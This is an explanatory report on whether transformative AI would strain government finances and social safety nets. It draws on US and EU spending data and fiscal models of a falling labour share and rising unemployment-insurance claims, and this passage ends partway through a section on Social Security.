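# Whether transformative AI would destabilise governments and charities and undermine existing social safety nets

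## What safety nets are made of and what they depend on

A social safety net is the public and charitable arrangements that support people who cannot support themselves, usually because they are old, ill, disabled, very young or out of work. In rich countries, most of this support is fairly recent. *Social spending*, a survey by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, reports that public social spending in 17 member states rose from 7.9 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP, the value of what a country produces in a year) in 1960 to 17.9 per cent in 2000.

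Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that can do most economically valuable work, with effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution or larger. If it replaced much human labour, many more people would need support. The institutions that provide that support might also be weaker than they are now, and how much weaker would depend on what keeps them running.

### The parts and their sizes

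Most safety-net money goes through social insurance, which provides benefits that people earn through contributions, usually a share of their wages. Workers who contribute for decades can draw a state pension, and those who contribute for a shorter time can claim unemployment benefit if they lose their jobs. Claimants do not have to be poor. The main American schemes are Social Security, which pays pensions to retired workers, survivors and disabled workers, and Medicare, which covers health care for people aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people.

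Means-tested benefits require no contribution record, but claimants must show that their income, and often their savings, fall below a limit. General taxation funds these benefits. The large American examples are Medicaid (health care for people on low incomes), the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP, help with buying food) and Supplemental Security Income (cash for poor people who are old or disabled). Public services such as schools, public hospitals and emergency relief provide help in kind rather than in cash.

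Charities also provide food banks, shelters and hardship grants. Their work is a small part of private social spending, which the OECD defines as money that non-governmental bodies, typically businesses, put towards social needs, for example through private health insurance and voluntary pension plans. This spending came to 12.8 per cent of GDP in the United States in 2021, against an OECD average of 3.5 per cent. Many Americans get their health insurance through an employer, so they can lose it along with their wages if they are laid off.

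Safety nets also include capital protection, which appears in no social budget. It is the state's set of safeguards for what people own: property law, deposit insurance, pension guarantees, stable money and the repayment of government bonds. Even people who live on a private pension and a bank account depend on the state, because those assets keep their value only while it upholds these safeguards.

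The table gives spending on the main programmes as a percentage of GDP. The American figures come from Ready, Salazar and Verboon (2026), who summarised benefit spending for the Congressional Budget Office, Congress's non-partisan budget forecaster. The German figures come from *Sozialbudget*, which is labour ministry data compiled by the social policy information service Sozialpolitik aktuell.

| Programme | United States, federal, fiscal year 2025 | Germany, 2024 |
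|---|---|---|
| State pensions, including disability pensions | 5.2 | 9.5 |
| Health care | 5.5 (Medicare 3.3, Medicaid 2.2) | 7.6 |
| Long-term care insurance | no separate programme | 1.5 |
| Unemployment insurance | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Means-tested basic support | about 0.6 (SNAP and Supplemental Security Income) | 1.4 (basic income support for jobseekers) |

Germany's social budget was 31.2 per cent of GDP in 2024. It reached 32 per cent, or €1.43 trillion, in 2025, according to *Rekordhoch*, a report on the ministry's latest figures by the employer-backed campaign group INSM. Federal benefit spending in the United States was 13.7 per cent of GDP. The gap between the two countries is smaller than those totals suggest, because the American figure excludes state and local spending and the large amount of private provision, while the German one includes employers' sick pay and occupational pensions.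 European totals also depend on the definition used. Eurostat's *Government expenditure on social protection* puts the EU at 19.2 per cent of GDP in 2023 on a narrow measure that counts health care separately. On the wider measure, the EU figure for 2025 is 27.5 per cent, ranging from 11.7 in Ireland to 32.4 in Austria, according to the Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus social protection spending rises to €6.59bn* (2026).

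### Who receives the money

*How Federal Spending is Distributed by Age* (Smetters, 2026) estimates that people aged 65 and over receive 62 per cent of the $4.4 trillion in US federal spending that Smetters could assign to an age group, or about $43,700 per head. People aged 26 to 64 receive 28 per cent (about $7,300 per head) and younger people 10 per cent (about $4,300 per head). Smetters produced these estimates partly by having language models interpret budget lines, and they leave out the state and local money that pays for most American schooling. Including that money would narrow the gap between old and young but not close it.

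European social spending also goes mostly to old age and health care. Old-age benefits took 41.5 per cent of EU social spending in 2025 and health care another 30 per cent, the Cyprus Mail reported. In Germany, the economic research institute ifo found that the share spent on old age and sickness had grown from just over 60 per cent in 1992 to about 70 per cent (Fiedler 2026, *Sozialbudget erreicht Rekordniveau*).

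AI would first displace people of working age, and cash for jobless people is one of the smallest items in either country's safety net. Even spending on working-age Americans goes mostly to other programmes. Smetters counts $357 billion for Medicaid and $216 billion for Social Security, compared with $40 billion for unemployment pay. Mass lay-offs would therefore add claims to programmes that governments have sized for ordinary recessions, while any loss of revenue would affect the much larger pension and health programmes.

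### The five things they need

All these arrangements need revenue, credit, working agencies, political will and a stable government.

Safety nets depend most plainly on revenue. The US government collected 17.2 per cent of GDP in fiscal year 2025 and spent 23.1 per cent, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026). In Germany, contributions from employers and insured people fund 64.7 per cent of social spending and taxes fund 33.5 per cent, according to Sozialpolitik aktuell's *Finanzierungsstruktur der Sozialleistungen 2000*. Contributions fund most of Germany's pensions, health insurance and unemployment insurance, while taxes fund all of its basic income support and child benefit. Wages are the main source of revenue in both countries.

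Governments borrow to cover the difference between what they spend and what they collect. The Congressional Budget Office (2026) projects a US federal deficit of $1.9 trillion this year, or 5.8 per cent of GDP, and a rise in federal debt from 101 per cent of GDP to 120 per cent in 2036, above the record of 106 per cent set in 1946. Interest already costs 3.3 per cent of GDP, the same as Medicare. In February the office assumed that the government would pay an average of 4.1 per cent on ten-year bonds in 2026. On 4 December the market rate was 5.04 per cent (Los Angeles Times, *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%*, 2026). One day's rate is a poor guide to a year's average, and lenders are still lending, but new borrowing is getting more expensive.

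Safety nets depend on working agencies as well as money, because officials must check each claim, work out the payment and send it. The longest federal shutdown on record, from 1 October to 12 November 2025, is a mild example of what happens when agencies are disrupted. The US statistical agencies largely stopped work, and Wallace (2025), in *Unemployment rate hit a four-year high last month*, reports that the government consequently published no unemployment rate for October, the first gap in nearly 80 years. Federal employment also fell by 162,000 in October, as resignations that the administration had offered earlier in the year took effect. The government still had revenue and credit but lacked an agreed budget, and for six weeks the agency that would detect a wave of AI lay-offs was not collecting data.

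Political will keeps legislators voting for the money. Smetters explains the tilt in spending towards pensioners with a standard model of voting in which young, middle-aged and old people each vote in their own interest. Young workers would do better to invest their contributions in capital markets, so they vote against a system in which today's workers pay today's pensions. Old people have stopped paying in, so they vote for it. Middle-aged people decide the outcome. They cannot get their past contributions back, and the pension they expect is worth more than what they still have to pay in, so they vote to keep the system. The model fits the pattern of spending, but other explanations would too. It also assumes a large group of voters who have paid in through work and expect to collect a pension.

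A stable government means lawful transfers of power, a state that controls its territory, and courts that enforce contracts. Capital protection depends on it most directly, because a bank deposit or a bond is a promise that only a legal system can enforce. The 2025 shutdown was a dispute within a government that remained in place, but a coup or a civil war could remove the other four supports at once.

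### A pensioner and a laid-off worker

A retired American bus driver of 75 might have a Social Security pension, Medicare and some savings in a bank. Taxes on current workers' pay fund most of the pension. Because they no longer cover the full cost, Social Security is drawing down a reserve, and the Treasury borrows to repay what it owes that reserve. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, in *CBO Releases February 2026 Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026), reports that on official projections the reserve will run out in 2032. The law then requires an across-the-board cut in benefits, although the Congressional Budget Office's baseline assumes that payments continue. Whether benefits are cut is up to Congress. The monthly pension also depends on an agency that keeps the driver's earnings record, and the safety of the savings depends on government deposit insurance and a currency that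 holds its value.

If an employer replaces a 40-year-old accounts clerk with software, a state agency has to confirm the clerk's past wages and approve the claim before it pays unemployment benefits. Employers fund these benefits through a payroll tax, and a state whose fund runs out can borrow from the federal government. Most states pay for no more than 26 weeks. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *The Employment Situation* (2026), counted 2.0 million Americans in October 2026 who had been out of work for 27 weeks or longer, more than a quarter of all unemployed people. A clerk out of work that long needs Congress to extend benefits, or else has to rely on SNAP, Medicaid and savings. The clerk also depends on stable government, both for a court that will make the employer pay any wages it still owes and for an economy calm enough for other firms to hire.

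The driver and the clerk face different risks. The driver has a long-standing claim that an agency pays more or less automatically and that a powerful bloc of voters defends, so the danger is a shortfall in government revenue or credit. The clerk's claim is new and short-term and depends on an official's decision, so the first threats to it would be an overloaded agency or an indifferent legislature.

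### The argument, link by link

The argument that transformative AI would undermine safety nets has four steps. First, AI replaces a large amount of human labour. Second, an institution loses something it needs as a result, such as tax revenue or voters' support. Third, the institution gives less help, and fourth, nothing replaces the lost help. People end up without support only if all four happen.

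There are reasons to doubt each one. AI may change jobs more than it removes them. A government that loses revenue can borrow for a time. Above all, an economy with transformative AI would produce more than today's, so the income that workers lost would go elsewhere. The Hindustan Times editorial *Prepare for an AI jobs apocalypse* predicts that it will appear as high profits in AI firms, chipmakers and data centres, where taxes on unusually high profits, land and natural resources could reach it. Society could afford the safety net, but it is disputed whether governments would be able and willing to collect the money in time. If rebuilding the tax system takes ten years, it could keep pace with a fifty-year transition, but in a three-year transition the clerk's savings would run out long before the new taxes came in.

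How much replacement the chain needs also depends on which support is at risk. Wages would have to fall a long way before pensions ran short of revenue, but much less replacement could cause a political backlash. The same leader cites the "China shock", in which perhaps 2 million Americans lost their jobs to Chinese competition between 1999 and 2011. That is no more than a typical month's lay-offs, yet the shock helped to bring Donald Trump to office and led to the highest tariffs since the 1930s.

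Strain, cuts and collapse are often confused, but each needs separate evidence. Under strain, people are entitled to the same support as before, but it becomes harder to deliver: claimants wait longer, offices answer fewer calls and the state borrows more. After a cut, the institution still works but gives people less than it promised, whether because of a vote, an automatic rule or inflation that outpaces payments. In a collapse, payments stop, and there may be no institution left to claim from. The United States already shows some strain in its deficit, and the 2032 reduction in Social Security would be a cut. A backlog at unemployment offices would be good evidence of strain, but no evidence that pensions were about to stop. A cut can prevent a collapse by reducing promises to what the state can pay.

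### Where things stand

None of this has happened yet. US unemployment was 4.0 per cent in November 2026, the lowest since January 2025, the Los Angeles Times reported. First-time claims for unemployment benefit had just fallen to their lowest in more than 57 years, according to The Straits Times' *US economy unexpectedly shed jobs in November; unemployment rate falls to 4%* (2026), and employers had 1.09 vacancies for every unemployed person. Investment in AI is adding factory and construction jobs.

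Other labour-market figures are weaker. Employers shed 6,000 jobs in November, wages grew by 3 per cent over the year, the slowest pace in almost six years, and young Americans are finding it very hard to get hired. The unemployment rate would also miss people who lost their jobs to AI and gave up looking for work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts people as unemployed only if they are available for work and have looked for it in the past four weeks, or if they expect recall from a lay-off. In October another 6.0 million people wanted a job but did not meet that test. In November 178,000 people left the workforce, though economists attribute the shrinking workforce mainly to retirements and the immigration crackdown.

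The Congressional Budget Office does not expect wages to collapse either. It expects generative AI to speed up productivity growth, and in February it projected that wages and salaries would stay at about 42 per cent of GDP through 2036.

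## How lost wages would change tax revenue and the cost of public services

If wages fell as a share of the economy, taxes on higher profits would replace only part of the lost revenue, because owners of capital generally pay tax at lower rates than workers. The cost of teachers, nurses and pensions would also rise as the economy grew. A government could therefore collect more money than before and still struggle to pay for them.

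### The budget formula

Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, put these effects into one equation for the primary deficit, which is government spending minus revenue, leaving out interest on debt. They measure everything as a share of value added, roughly the value of what an economy produces before consumption taxes:

> deficit = E − (tL × L) − (tK × (1 − L)) − (tC × (1 − E)) − R

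E is spending on public services such as schools, hospitals and social care. L is the labour share, the fraction of national income that goes to workers, and 1 − L is the fraction that goes to owners of capital. The tax rates on labour income, capital income and private consumption are tL, tK and tC. The consumption tax applies to 1 − E because households pay it on what they buy, not on public services. R is other taxes minus cash benefits and any remaining spending.

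Their figures for the European Union in 2023 give a sense of scale.

| Term | Calculation | Share of value added (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Public services | E | 18.3 |
| Tax on labour income | 37.0% of 51.9 | 19.2 |
| Tax on capital income | 19.6% of 48.1 | 9.4 |
| Tax on private consumption | 19.6% of 81.7 | 16.0 |

The three taxes raise 44.6 per cent of value added, and public services cost 18.3 per cent. The remaining 26.3 per cent has to cover R, and pensions and other cash benefits alone cost 17.6 per cent.

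If tax rates stay the same and R grows in step with the economy, only E and L can change the deficit. A one-point rise in E adds about 1.2 points to the deficit, because the government spends an extra point and loses the consumption tax on the private spending that the services displace. A one-point fall in L adds about 0.17 points, because income once taxed at 37 per cent is now taxed at 19.6 per cent.

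A modest fall in the labour share would therefore do limited damage to public budgets. The global corporate labour share fell by about five percentage points between 1975 and 2012. A fall twice as large, of about ten points, would cost the average EU government budget about 1.7 per cent of value added, not counting any change in services.

The cost varies a lot between countries. The Economist estimated the effect of a ten-point fall, as reported in Hindustan Times' *How the AI boom could worsen the rich world's fiscal crunch*. If spending stayed constant relative to GDP, Italy's deficit could more than double as a share of GDP, with France and Germany not far behind. Australia and South Korea would lose little because they tax capital relatively heavily.

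### A worked example

In an illustrative economy that produces 100, the government taxes labour income at 35 per cent and capital income at 20 per cent, and collects no other taxes. AI then raises output by 12 per cent and cuts the labour share from 60 to 50 per cent.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 112 |
| Labour income | 60 | 56 |
| Capital income | 40 | 56 |
| Tax on labour income | 21.0 | 19.6 |
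| Tax on capital income | 8.0 | 11.2 |
| Total revenue | 29.0 | 30.8 |
| Revenue as a share of output | 29.0% | 27.5% |

Revenue rises by about 6 per cent, half as fast as output. If the government keeps spending 29, it has a surplus of 1.8. If its spending grows with the economy, to about 32.5, it has a deficit of 1.7, or 1.5 per cent of output.

Total revenue would fall only if growth were weak. With the labour share at 50 per cent, the economy needs to grow by about 5.5 per cent for the government to collect as much as it did before (29 per cent of the original output). In the extreme case, where AI does all the work and wages disappear, the government collects 20 per cent of output. The economy would then have to be 45 per cent larger to raise the same revenue, and far more people would need support. Transformative AI might well produce that much growth, but not necessarily in the years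 when wages disappeared.

### Why public services get dearer

A car factory needs far fewer workers per car than it did fifty years ago, but a hospital ward still needs roughly as many nurses. When rising productivity pushes up factory wages, the hospital has to match them or lose its staff, so an hour of nursing becomes more expensive relative to a car. This is called the Baumol effect, after the economist William Baumol, who argued in 1967 that city budgets would keep rising for this reason.

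AI could produce the same effect. In the data that Bastani and colleagues use, employees' pay makes up 78 per cent of value added in public administration, education, health and social work, but only 46 per cent in the rest of the economy, so wage rises increase costs more in public services. AI may also take over tasks in hospitals and schools more slowly than in private firms, because regulators are cautious or because people want a human to do the work.

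The size of the effect depends on how much wages rise. In the main European scenario they rise by only 2.8 per cent, which makes a unit of public services 1.5 per cent more expensive relative to private goods. That adds very little to the deficit.

### Results for the European Union

Bastani and colleagues calculated what would happen if AI and other capital took over a further 5 per cent of all tasks in the private sector and 2.5 per cent in public services, with each newly automated task costing 20 per cent less at first. The scenario is an illustration, not a forecast. They compared two policies. Under one, the government provides the amount of public services that households would choose if they had to pay what the services cost. Under the other, it freezes the number of school places, hospital treatments and hours of care.

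| EU-27, main scenario | Services follow demand | Services frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in output | 12.3% | 14.0% |
| Growth in public services | 11.3% | 0% |
| Effect on the deficit through the tax base (points of value added) | +0.79 | +0.91 |
| Effect through spending on services | +0.09 | −2.45 |
| Total change in the deficit | +0.87 | −1.54 |

(Components may not add up exactly because of rounding.)

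If public services kept pace with demand, the deficit would rise by nearly one point of value added, almost entirely because income would shift towards lightly taxed capital. If services were frozen, the deficit would fall by about 1.5 points, because the same schools and hospitals would take up a smaller share of a larger economy. Private consumption would then grow by 17 per cent, but the state would provide no more care or schooling than before.

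Public services could grow by 7.3 per cent without adding to the deficit, but that would not cover everything a richer population would want. Whether AI eases or strains the budget therefore depends a good deal on what voters come to expect.

Automating public services faster does not reduce the deficit here. The deficit rises by 0.92 points if AI spreads through public services as fast as through private firms, compared with 0.83 points if public services see no new automation. All of the additional income goes to capital, which is taxed lightly. Services also get cheaper, but spending hardly falls because the larger economy raises demand for them.

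The deficit rises in all 27 countries when services follow demand, by between 0.41 points in Luxembourg and 1.43 points in Slovakia. Luxembourg taxes labour only about 7 points more heavily than capital, and Slovakia 29 points more. The ranking of the other countries is less reliable because the economists count self-employed people's income as capital income. When they treated two-thirds of it as wages instead, Greece dropped from second to twenty-third.

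The model is a limited guide to transformative AI because it covers only moderate automation and everyone in it keeps a job. Its largest scenarios automate at most 10 per cent of private-sector tasks, and output grows by between a quarter and a third. Unemployment would reduce labour-tax receipts and raise benefit spending, so the economists expect their results to understate the strain.

### Countries without AI companies

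The results above assume that a country's own residents receive all the income from the new capital. Most of the leading AI companies are American or Chinese, so a European country might pay foreign firms for the AI that replaces its workers.

Bastani and colleagues tested the case in which residents keep the capital they already own and foreign investors finance everything that AI adds. If the government taxes capital income where its owners live, the deficit rises by 2.9 points of value added, whether services follow demand or stay frozen. Residents' income grows only through the small rise in wages, so their demand for services barely grows, and the income that leaves the country escapes both the capital tax and the consumption tax. If the government instead taxes capital where it operates, foreign owners pay, and the deficit rises by 0.8 points when services follow demand and by 0.2 points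 when they are frozen.

In the worked example, capital income grew by 16. If all of that increase went abroad untaxed, GDP would still be 12 per cent higher, but government revenue would fall from 29 to 27.6 and residents' total income would fall from 100 to 96.

Ieong, Saputra and colleagues, in *When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base*, reach a similar view for an average OECD country. Across the six ten-year scenarios they simulated, cumulative tax revenue ranges from roughly flat to 15 per cent lower, and the worst loss reaches 28 per cent once they include support for displaced workers. Besides profits that go abroad, they point to free or very cheap AI services, which make people better off but leave the government nothing to tax.

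The average OECD country raises about half of its tax revenue from labour and another 30 per cent from consumption, according to Mint's *How to share the AI windfall*. Consumption taxes would limit the loss of revenue, because people without wages still buy things if someone supports them. But a consumption tax collects nothing from owners who live and shop in another country.

### RAND's four scenarios for the United States

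The United States has many of the AI companies, but it has no national consumption tax and relies heavily on taxing wages. The policy research institute RAND estimates that taxes on labour bring in about two-thirds of federal revenue. The top 10 per cent of earners pay 76 per cent of federal income tax, which is roughly a third of all federal revenue. Many of them are lawyers, analysts and software developers, whose work AI may take over first. RAND therefore compares the fiscal shock of losing even a tenth of high earners' jobs to that of a recession.

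RAND simulated a 10 per cent shock to employment, varying two assumptions. Displaced workers find either comparable new jobs or none. AI companies either charge monopoly prices or are forced by competition, for instance from freely available models, to charge little more than it costs to run the system. The table gives the changes in federal revenue in percentage points of GDP. Freedom Bunker's *Robo-cession* (2026) reports RAND's totals and the two business-tax figures for competitive AI. The labour-tax figures marked with an asterisk are the total minus the change in business taxes.

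| Scenario | Business taxes | Labour taxes | Total revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monopoly AI, workers find new jobs | +0.8 | +0.2* | +1.0 |
| Monopoly AI, no new jobs | +0.2 | −1.5 | −1.3 |
| Competitive AI, workers find new jobs | −0.9 | +1.6* | +0.7 |
| Competitive AI, no new jobs | −2.1 | +0.5* | −1.6 |

Under current law these taxes raise 16.8 per cent of GDP, 14.0 points from labour and 2.8 from business. The worst case would remove nearly a tenth of that revenue and add more than a quarter to this year's projected deficit. Whether workers find new jobs changes revenue by 2.3 points of GDP, while the price of AI changes it by only 0.3 points.

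In the competitive case, RAND expects deflation, a general fall in prices. Firms that buy cheap AI also compete with one another, so they would pass their savings on to customers. The work of managers, accountants and lawyers is part of the cost of nearly everything, so prices would fall across the economy. Profits would shrink, reducing tax receipts, but the government would still owe the same number of dollars.

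Suppose prices fall by 10 per cent while real output stays the same, so that GDP in dollars also falls by 10 per cent. In the worst case, federal revenue is 15.2 per cent of that smaller GDP, and the dollars collected fall by about 19 per cent. Federal debt, now 101 per cent of GDP, rises to 112 per cent without any new borrowing. The smaller GDP may also explain why labour taxes appear to rise in the competitive scenarios, as Freedom Bunker suggests.

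Falling prices also help a government, since each dollar of revenue buys more. In this illustration, the purchasing power of revenue falls by less than 10 per cent, about half the percentage fall in dollar revenue. Deflation does harm mainly by raising the real value of debts and other payments fixed in dollars. Central banks also try to prevent it, and *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor* (Price and Suresh, 2026), the longer RAND study on the subject, suggests that monetary or fiscal policy could support spending if prices began to fall.

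RAND describes its scenarios as extreme end points. The revenue gains in the two optimistic ones probably apply only after displaced workers have finished looking for new jobs, because Price and Suresh warn that the shock would match a recession even if those workers found similarly paid jobs. The totals also leave out the cost of the unemployment benefits and other support that these workers would claim.

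### How far growth would make up the loss

Studies that assume faster growth reach more hopeful conclusions. Researchers at Yale's Budget Lab project that rapid AI growth could add up to $216 billion to federal revenue by 2030, though the gain would be smaller if more of the new income went to capital (TaxProf Blog, *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System*, 2026). *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?* (Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash, 2026) finds that a once-in-a-generation rise in productivity could cut the annual deficit from about 6 per cent of GDP to 2 per cent. It also lists five factors that could offset more than half of that gain, including the shift from labour to capital income, higher interest rates, and longer lives that add to pension costs.

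The lower tax rate on capital income has a large effect on government debt over decades. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) considers a scenario in which AI adds one percentage point a year to productivity growth for 30 years and permanently displaces many workers. The Congressional Budget Office projects that US federal debt will be 175 per cent of GDP by the end of that period. If well-off households received the new income as a mixture of wages and returns on capital, they would pay about 26 per cent of it in tax, and debt would be about 81 per cent of GDP. If all of it went to capital, the paper assumes a tax rate of 15 per cent, and debt would be about 126 per cent of GDP.

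Dynan and colleagues estimate that 15 per cent rate by averaging a rate of roughly 10 per cent on ordinary new investment and a combined rate of 28 per cent on existing assets and unusually high profits, then allowing for evasion. A different mix of the two would change the result a lot. The top federal rate on wages is 37 per cent, compared with 21 per cent on corporate profits and 23.8 per cent on long-term capital gains, according to Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026). Most owners pay less than those rates on capital because they can delay selling assets and write off new equipment quickly.

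Recent American data loosely fit the concern. The Hindustan Times article reports that corporate profits before tax grew by $1.2 trillion, or 30 per cent, in a year while receipts from corporate taxes fell sharply. Receipts fell partly because a recent change in the law, which is not specific to AI, lets firms deduct more of their investment. Corporate taxes now make up only about 6 per cent of federal revenue, against 52 per cent from individual income taxes, according to Fortune (2026).

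### Whether revenue would fall at all

*AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income*, published by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argues that fears for the tax base are overblown. It calculates that federal revenue is about $4.7 trillion with a labour share of 57 per cent, and that ordinary growth would lift it to about $4.9 trillion the next year. To cancel that increase, the labour share would have to drop to roughly 52 per cent within a single year, but over the past 73 years it has fallen by an average of only 0.1 per cent a year. Revenue would then start growing again unless the labour share kept falling, to about 47 per cent in the second year and 21 per cent in the tenth.

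The calculation is sound, and it is cautious in one respect, because ITIF subtracts the tax lost on wages but adds nothing for the tax that owners would pay on the profits replacing them. The worked example above points the same way, with revenue rising by 6 per cent despite a ten-point fall in the labour share.

The conclusions of ITIF and of Bastani and colleagues can both be true of the same economy. ITIF tested whether the government would collect fewer dollars than before, whereas Bastani and colleagues tested whether revenue would keep up in an economy where people want more public services and those services cost more. In Bastani and colleagues' main scenario, wages and labour-tax receipts rise by 2.8 per cent and capital income by 23 per cent, so revenue grows, but the deficit still widens by 0.87 points.

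The difference between the two tests grows over time. ITIF's revenue figures imply growth of about 4 per cent a year, including inflation. At that rate, the economy would be nearly 50 per cent larger in dollars after ten years, and pensions and nurses' pay would have risen too. A government that still collected $4.7 trillion could pay for only about two-thirds of a safety net whose cost had grown at the same rate.

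ITIF also notes that the American labour share has stayed mostly between 57 and 64 per cent since the 1950s, through the spread of computers and the internet, because displaced workers moved into new occupations. This history is good evidence against a sudden five-point drop caused by the AI now in use, but weaker evidence about AI that could do most valuable work, including much of the work in the new occupations.

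How many workers AI would have to replace to strain public finances therefore depends on what counts as strain. Any lasting fall in labour's share of income would open a small gap between tax revenue and the cost of a safety net that grows with the economy. For the amount collected to fall, the labour share would have to drop by several percentage points every year, or wages would have to shrink while the economy barely grew. Most of the revenue would disappear only if AI replaced nearly all workers and the profits were untaxed or foreign-owned.

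### If wages rise first

Wages might also rise steeply before they fall. As long as some necessary work still needs people, cheaper AI makes that work more valuable. A clinic whose paperwork costs almost nothing can afford to treat more patients, but it has to compete for doctors to do so. Jackson and Kanik (2026) model this effect in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*. In their model, pay rises in line with GDP for workers whom AI cannot replace, such as doctors, teachers and managers, and faster for engineers and others who build AI. Pay falls for translators, customer-service staff and others whose work AI can do, even while the economy grows.

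On this argument, governments could collect strong income-tax receipts for years before labour became unnecessary, and use them to pay down debt or build a reserve. The wage gains would go largely to high earners, who pay the highest tax rates.

The counterargument is that public costs would also rise. In Jackson and Kanik's model, pay rises for teachers and doctors, among others, and in most rich countries the state pays for many of them. If teachers' pay grows as fast as the economy, employing the same number of teachers takes the same share of GDP each year, and hiring more takes a larger share. Pensions also rise with wages, at least in part. In the United States, new retirees' benefits rise with wages, as Dynan and colleagues explain, while existing retirees get increases that match prices.

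Because of that partial link, budget projections may be too optimistic. In the mildest scenario that Dynan and colleagues consider, AI adds half a percentage point a year to productivity growth and everyone's income rises proportionally. Debt ends up 39 percentage points of GDP lower after 30 years, but 30 of those points come from spending growing more slowly than the economy and only 2 from higher revenue. Congress may not allow this, because retired people would fall behind workers and some poorer families would earn too much to qualify for help. Over six decades, neither federal revenue nor spending on benefits outside Social Security and the main health programmes has shown a trend relative to GDP.

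Bastani and colleagues find the same for Europe. If cash benefits followed wages instead of growing with the economy, their cost would fall by about 1.5 points of value added in the main scenario, more than the 0.87-point rise in the deficit. If they followed prices, it would fall by about 2 points. A government could therefore close the gap without voting for a cut, but pensioners would become steadily poorer relative to everyone else.

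Wages might not rise at all. They rise in the European model because firms can rent unlimited extra capital at a fixed price. When Bastani and colleagues held the amount of capital constant, wages fell by 9 to 10 per cent because displaced workers competed for the remaining tasks. The deficit still rose by 0.47 points if services followed demand. Data centres and power stations take years to build, so the early part of a fast transition might look more like the case with constant capital.

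A boom in wages followed by a collapse would be the hardest sequence for a pension system. People who retired during the boom would have pensions based on unusually high wages, and under American rules those pensions would keep rising with prices. If AI later replaced most of the remaining workers, payroll tax revenue would shrink while the government still owed those pensions. A government that had spent the extra revenue from the boom would enter the collapse with larger commitments than it has now.

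## How benefit programmes would cope with a sudden wave of claims

If AI displaced several million Americans within a year, most of those who qualified for help would turn first to unemployment insurance. Each state runs its own scheme with its own reserve. Together the reserves could support roughly 6 million extra claimants for 26 weeks. Beyond that, the schemes would depend on federal loans and emergency laws, as they did in 2020.

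### How states finance unemployment pay

The payroll tax that funds unemployment benefits applies to only part of each worker's wages, and each state keeps the proceeds in an account at the US Treasury. A smaller federal tax on employers covers administration and supports loans to states that run out of money for benefits.

To claim unemployment insurance, people must have earned enough over roughly the past year and lost their job through no fault of their own. These rules exclude most self-employed and gig workers, people who resign, and graduates who have not yet found a job. The exclusion of graduates matters for AI because firms can shrink their workforces by not hiring instead of laying people off.

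Even when jobs are plentiful, most unemployed Americans do not receive unemployment benefits. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program Outlook* forecasts average unemployment of 4.0 per cent in fiscal year 2026, or nearly 7 million people, but expects only about 2 million people, 1.3 per cent of insured workers, to be drawing benefits. The average claim lasts 15 weeks and pays about $469 a week, or about $7,100 in total. The department expects 5.8 million people to start drawing benefits during the year and 2 million to use up their entitlement, so about a third of claimants reach the time limit. The usual limit is 26 weeks, but some states set a shorter one, and Florida's can be as short as 12. A permanent programme adds some weeks when a state's unemployment rises sharply, and Congress has added more in past recessions.

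Federal law sets no minimum reserve for state unemployment insurance. The recommended minimum would pay for one year of benefits at the average rate of a state's three most expensive recent years. On 1 January 2026, only 18 of the 53 states and territories met it, compared with 31 at the start of 2020, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *State Unemployment Insurance Trust Fund Solvency Report 2026* (2026). Twelve had less than half the recommended minimum. The 53 accounts held $75.3 billion in total. Even after several years of low unemployment, California's account was almost empty and the state owed the federal government $21.4 billion, about 90 per cent of its peak debt in 2021.

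At the average state benefit of $465 a week, 26 weeks of support costs about $12,100 per person, so the $75.3 billion in state reserves would pay for 6.2 million people, or 4 per cent of insured workers. States with low reserves would run out much sooner, because states do not share their reserves, and shrinking payrolls would also reduce the tax revenue that refills them.

States have borrowed $111 billion from the federal government since the start of 2020 to keep paying unemployment benefits. If a state does not repay within about two years, the federal tax on its employers rises by 0.3 percentage points a year. California's employers paid 1.8 per cent for 2025 instead of the standard 0.6 per cent. The tax applies only to the first $7,000 of pay, so they paid $126 per worker rather than $42. In February the department warned that a further surcharge could raise the 2026 rate to as much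 as 5.9 per cent, or $413 per worker. These increases would make people more expensive to employ just as software became cheaper, although a few hundred dollars would rarely decide whether a firm kept someone.

Weak reserves also hold down benefits between recessions. The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, cites research showing that legislators do not raise benefits in line with the economy when schemes are poorly funded.

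A slow transition would give states time to prepare. Federal budget planners assume unemployment of 3.7 per cent in every year from 2027 to 2031, and on that assumption state reserves, net of loans, rise from $65 billion to $132 billion. The planners budget nothing for extended benefits and less than $4.6 billion a year for administration.

### Why states would cut other support

The federal government can run a deficit in a recession, but laws or constitutional rules of varying strictness require nearly every state to balance its operating budget. When income and sales tax revenue falls, a state must therefore raise taxes, spend its savings or cut services.

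Medicaid makes the problem worse, because states pay part of its cost and more people qualify when jobs disappear. Suppose a state collects and spends $50 billion a year, including $15 billion on Medicaid. Lay-offs cut its revenue by 5 per cent and raise its Medicaid costs by 10 per cent, leaving a gap of $4 billion. If legislators protect Medicaid, they have to cut everything else, including schools and the offices that process claims, by about 11 per cent. A reserve of $5 billion would cover the gap for one year but not two. A permanent loss of wages would exhaust state reserves, which are better suited to temporary recessions.

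After the 2008 financial crisis, state and local governments cut roughly 700,000 jobs over about five years. During the pandemic, Congress prevented a repeat by giving them $350 billion in 2021 and paying a larger share of Medicaid. States would likewise depend on federal money to keep up services in a long AI transition.

### Pensions that depend on payroll taxes

Social Security faces a slower danger. In 2026 it collects 12.4 per cent of wages up to $184,500, half from the worker and half from the employer. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Security*, the programme's costs have exceeded its tax revenue since 2010. The reserve that covers the difference peaked at $2.91 trillion in 2020.

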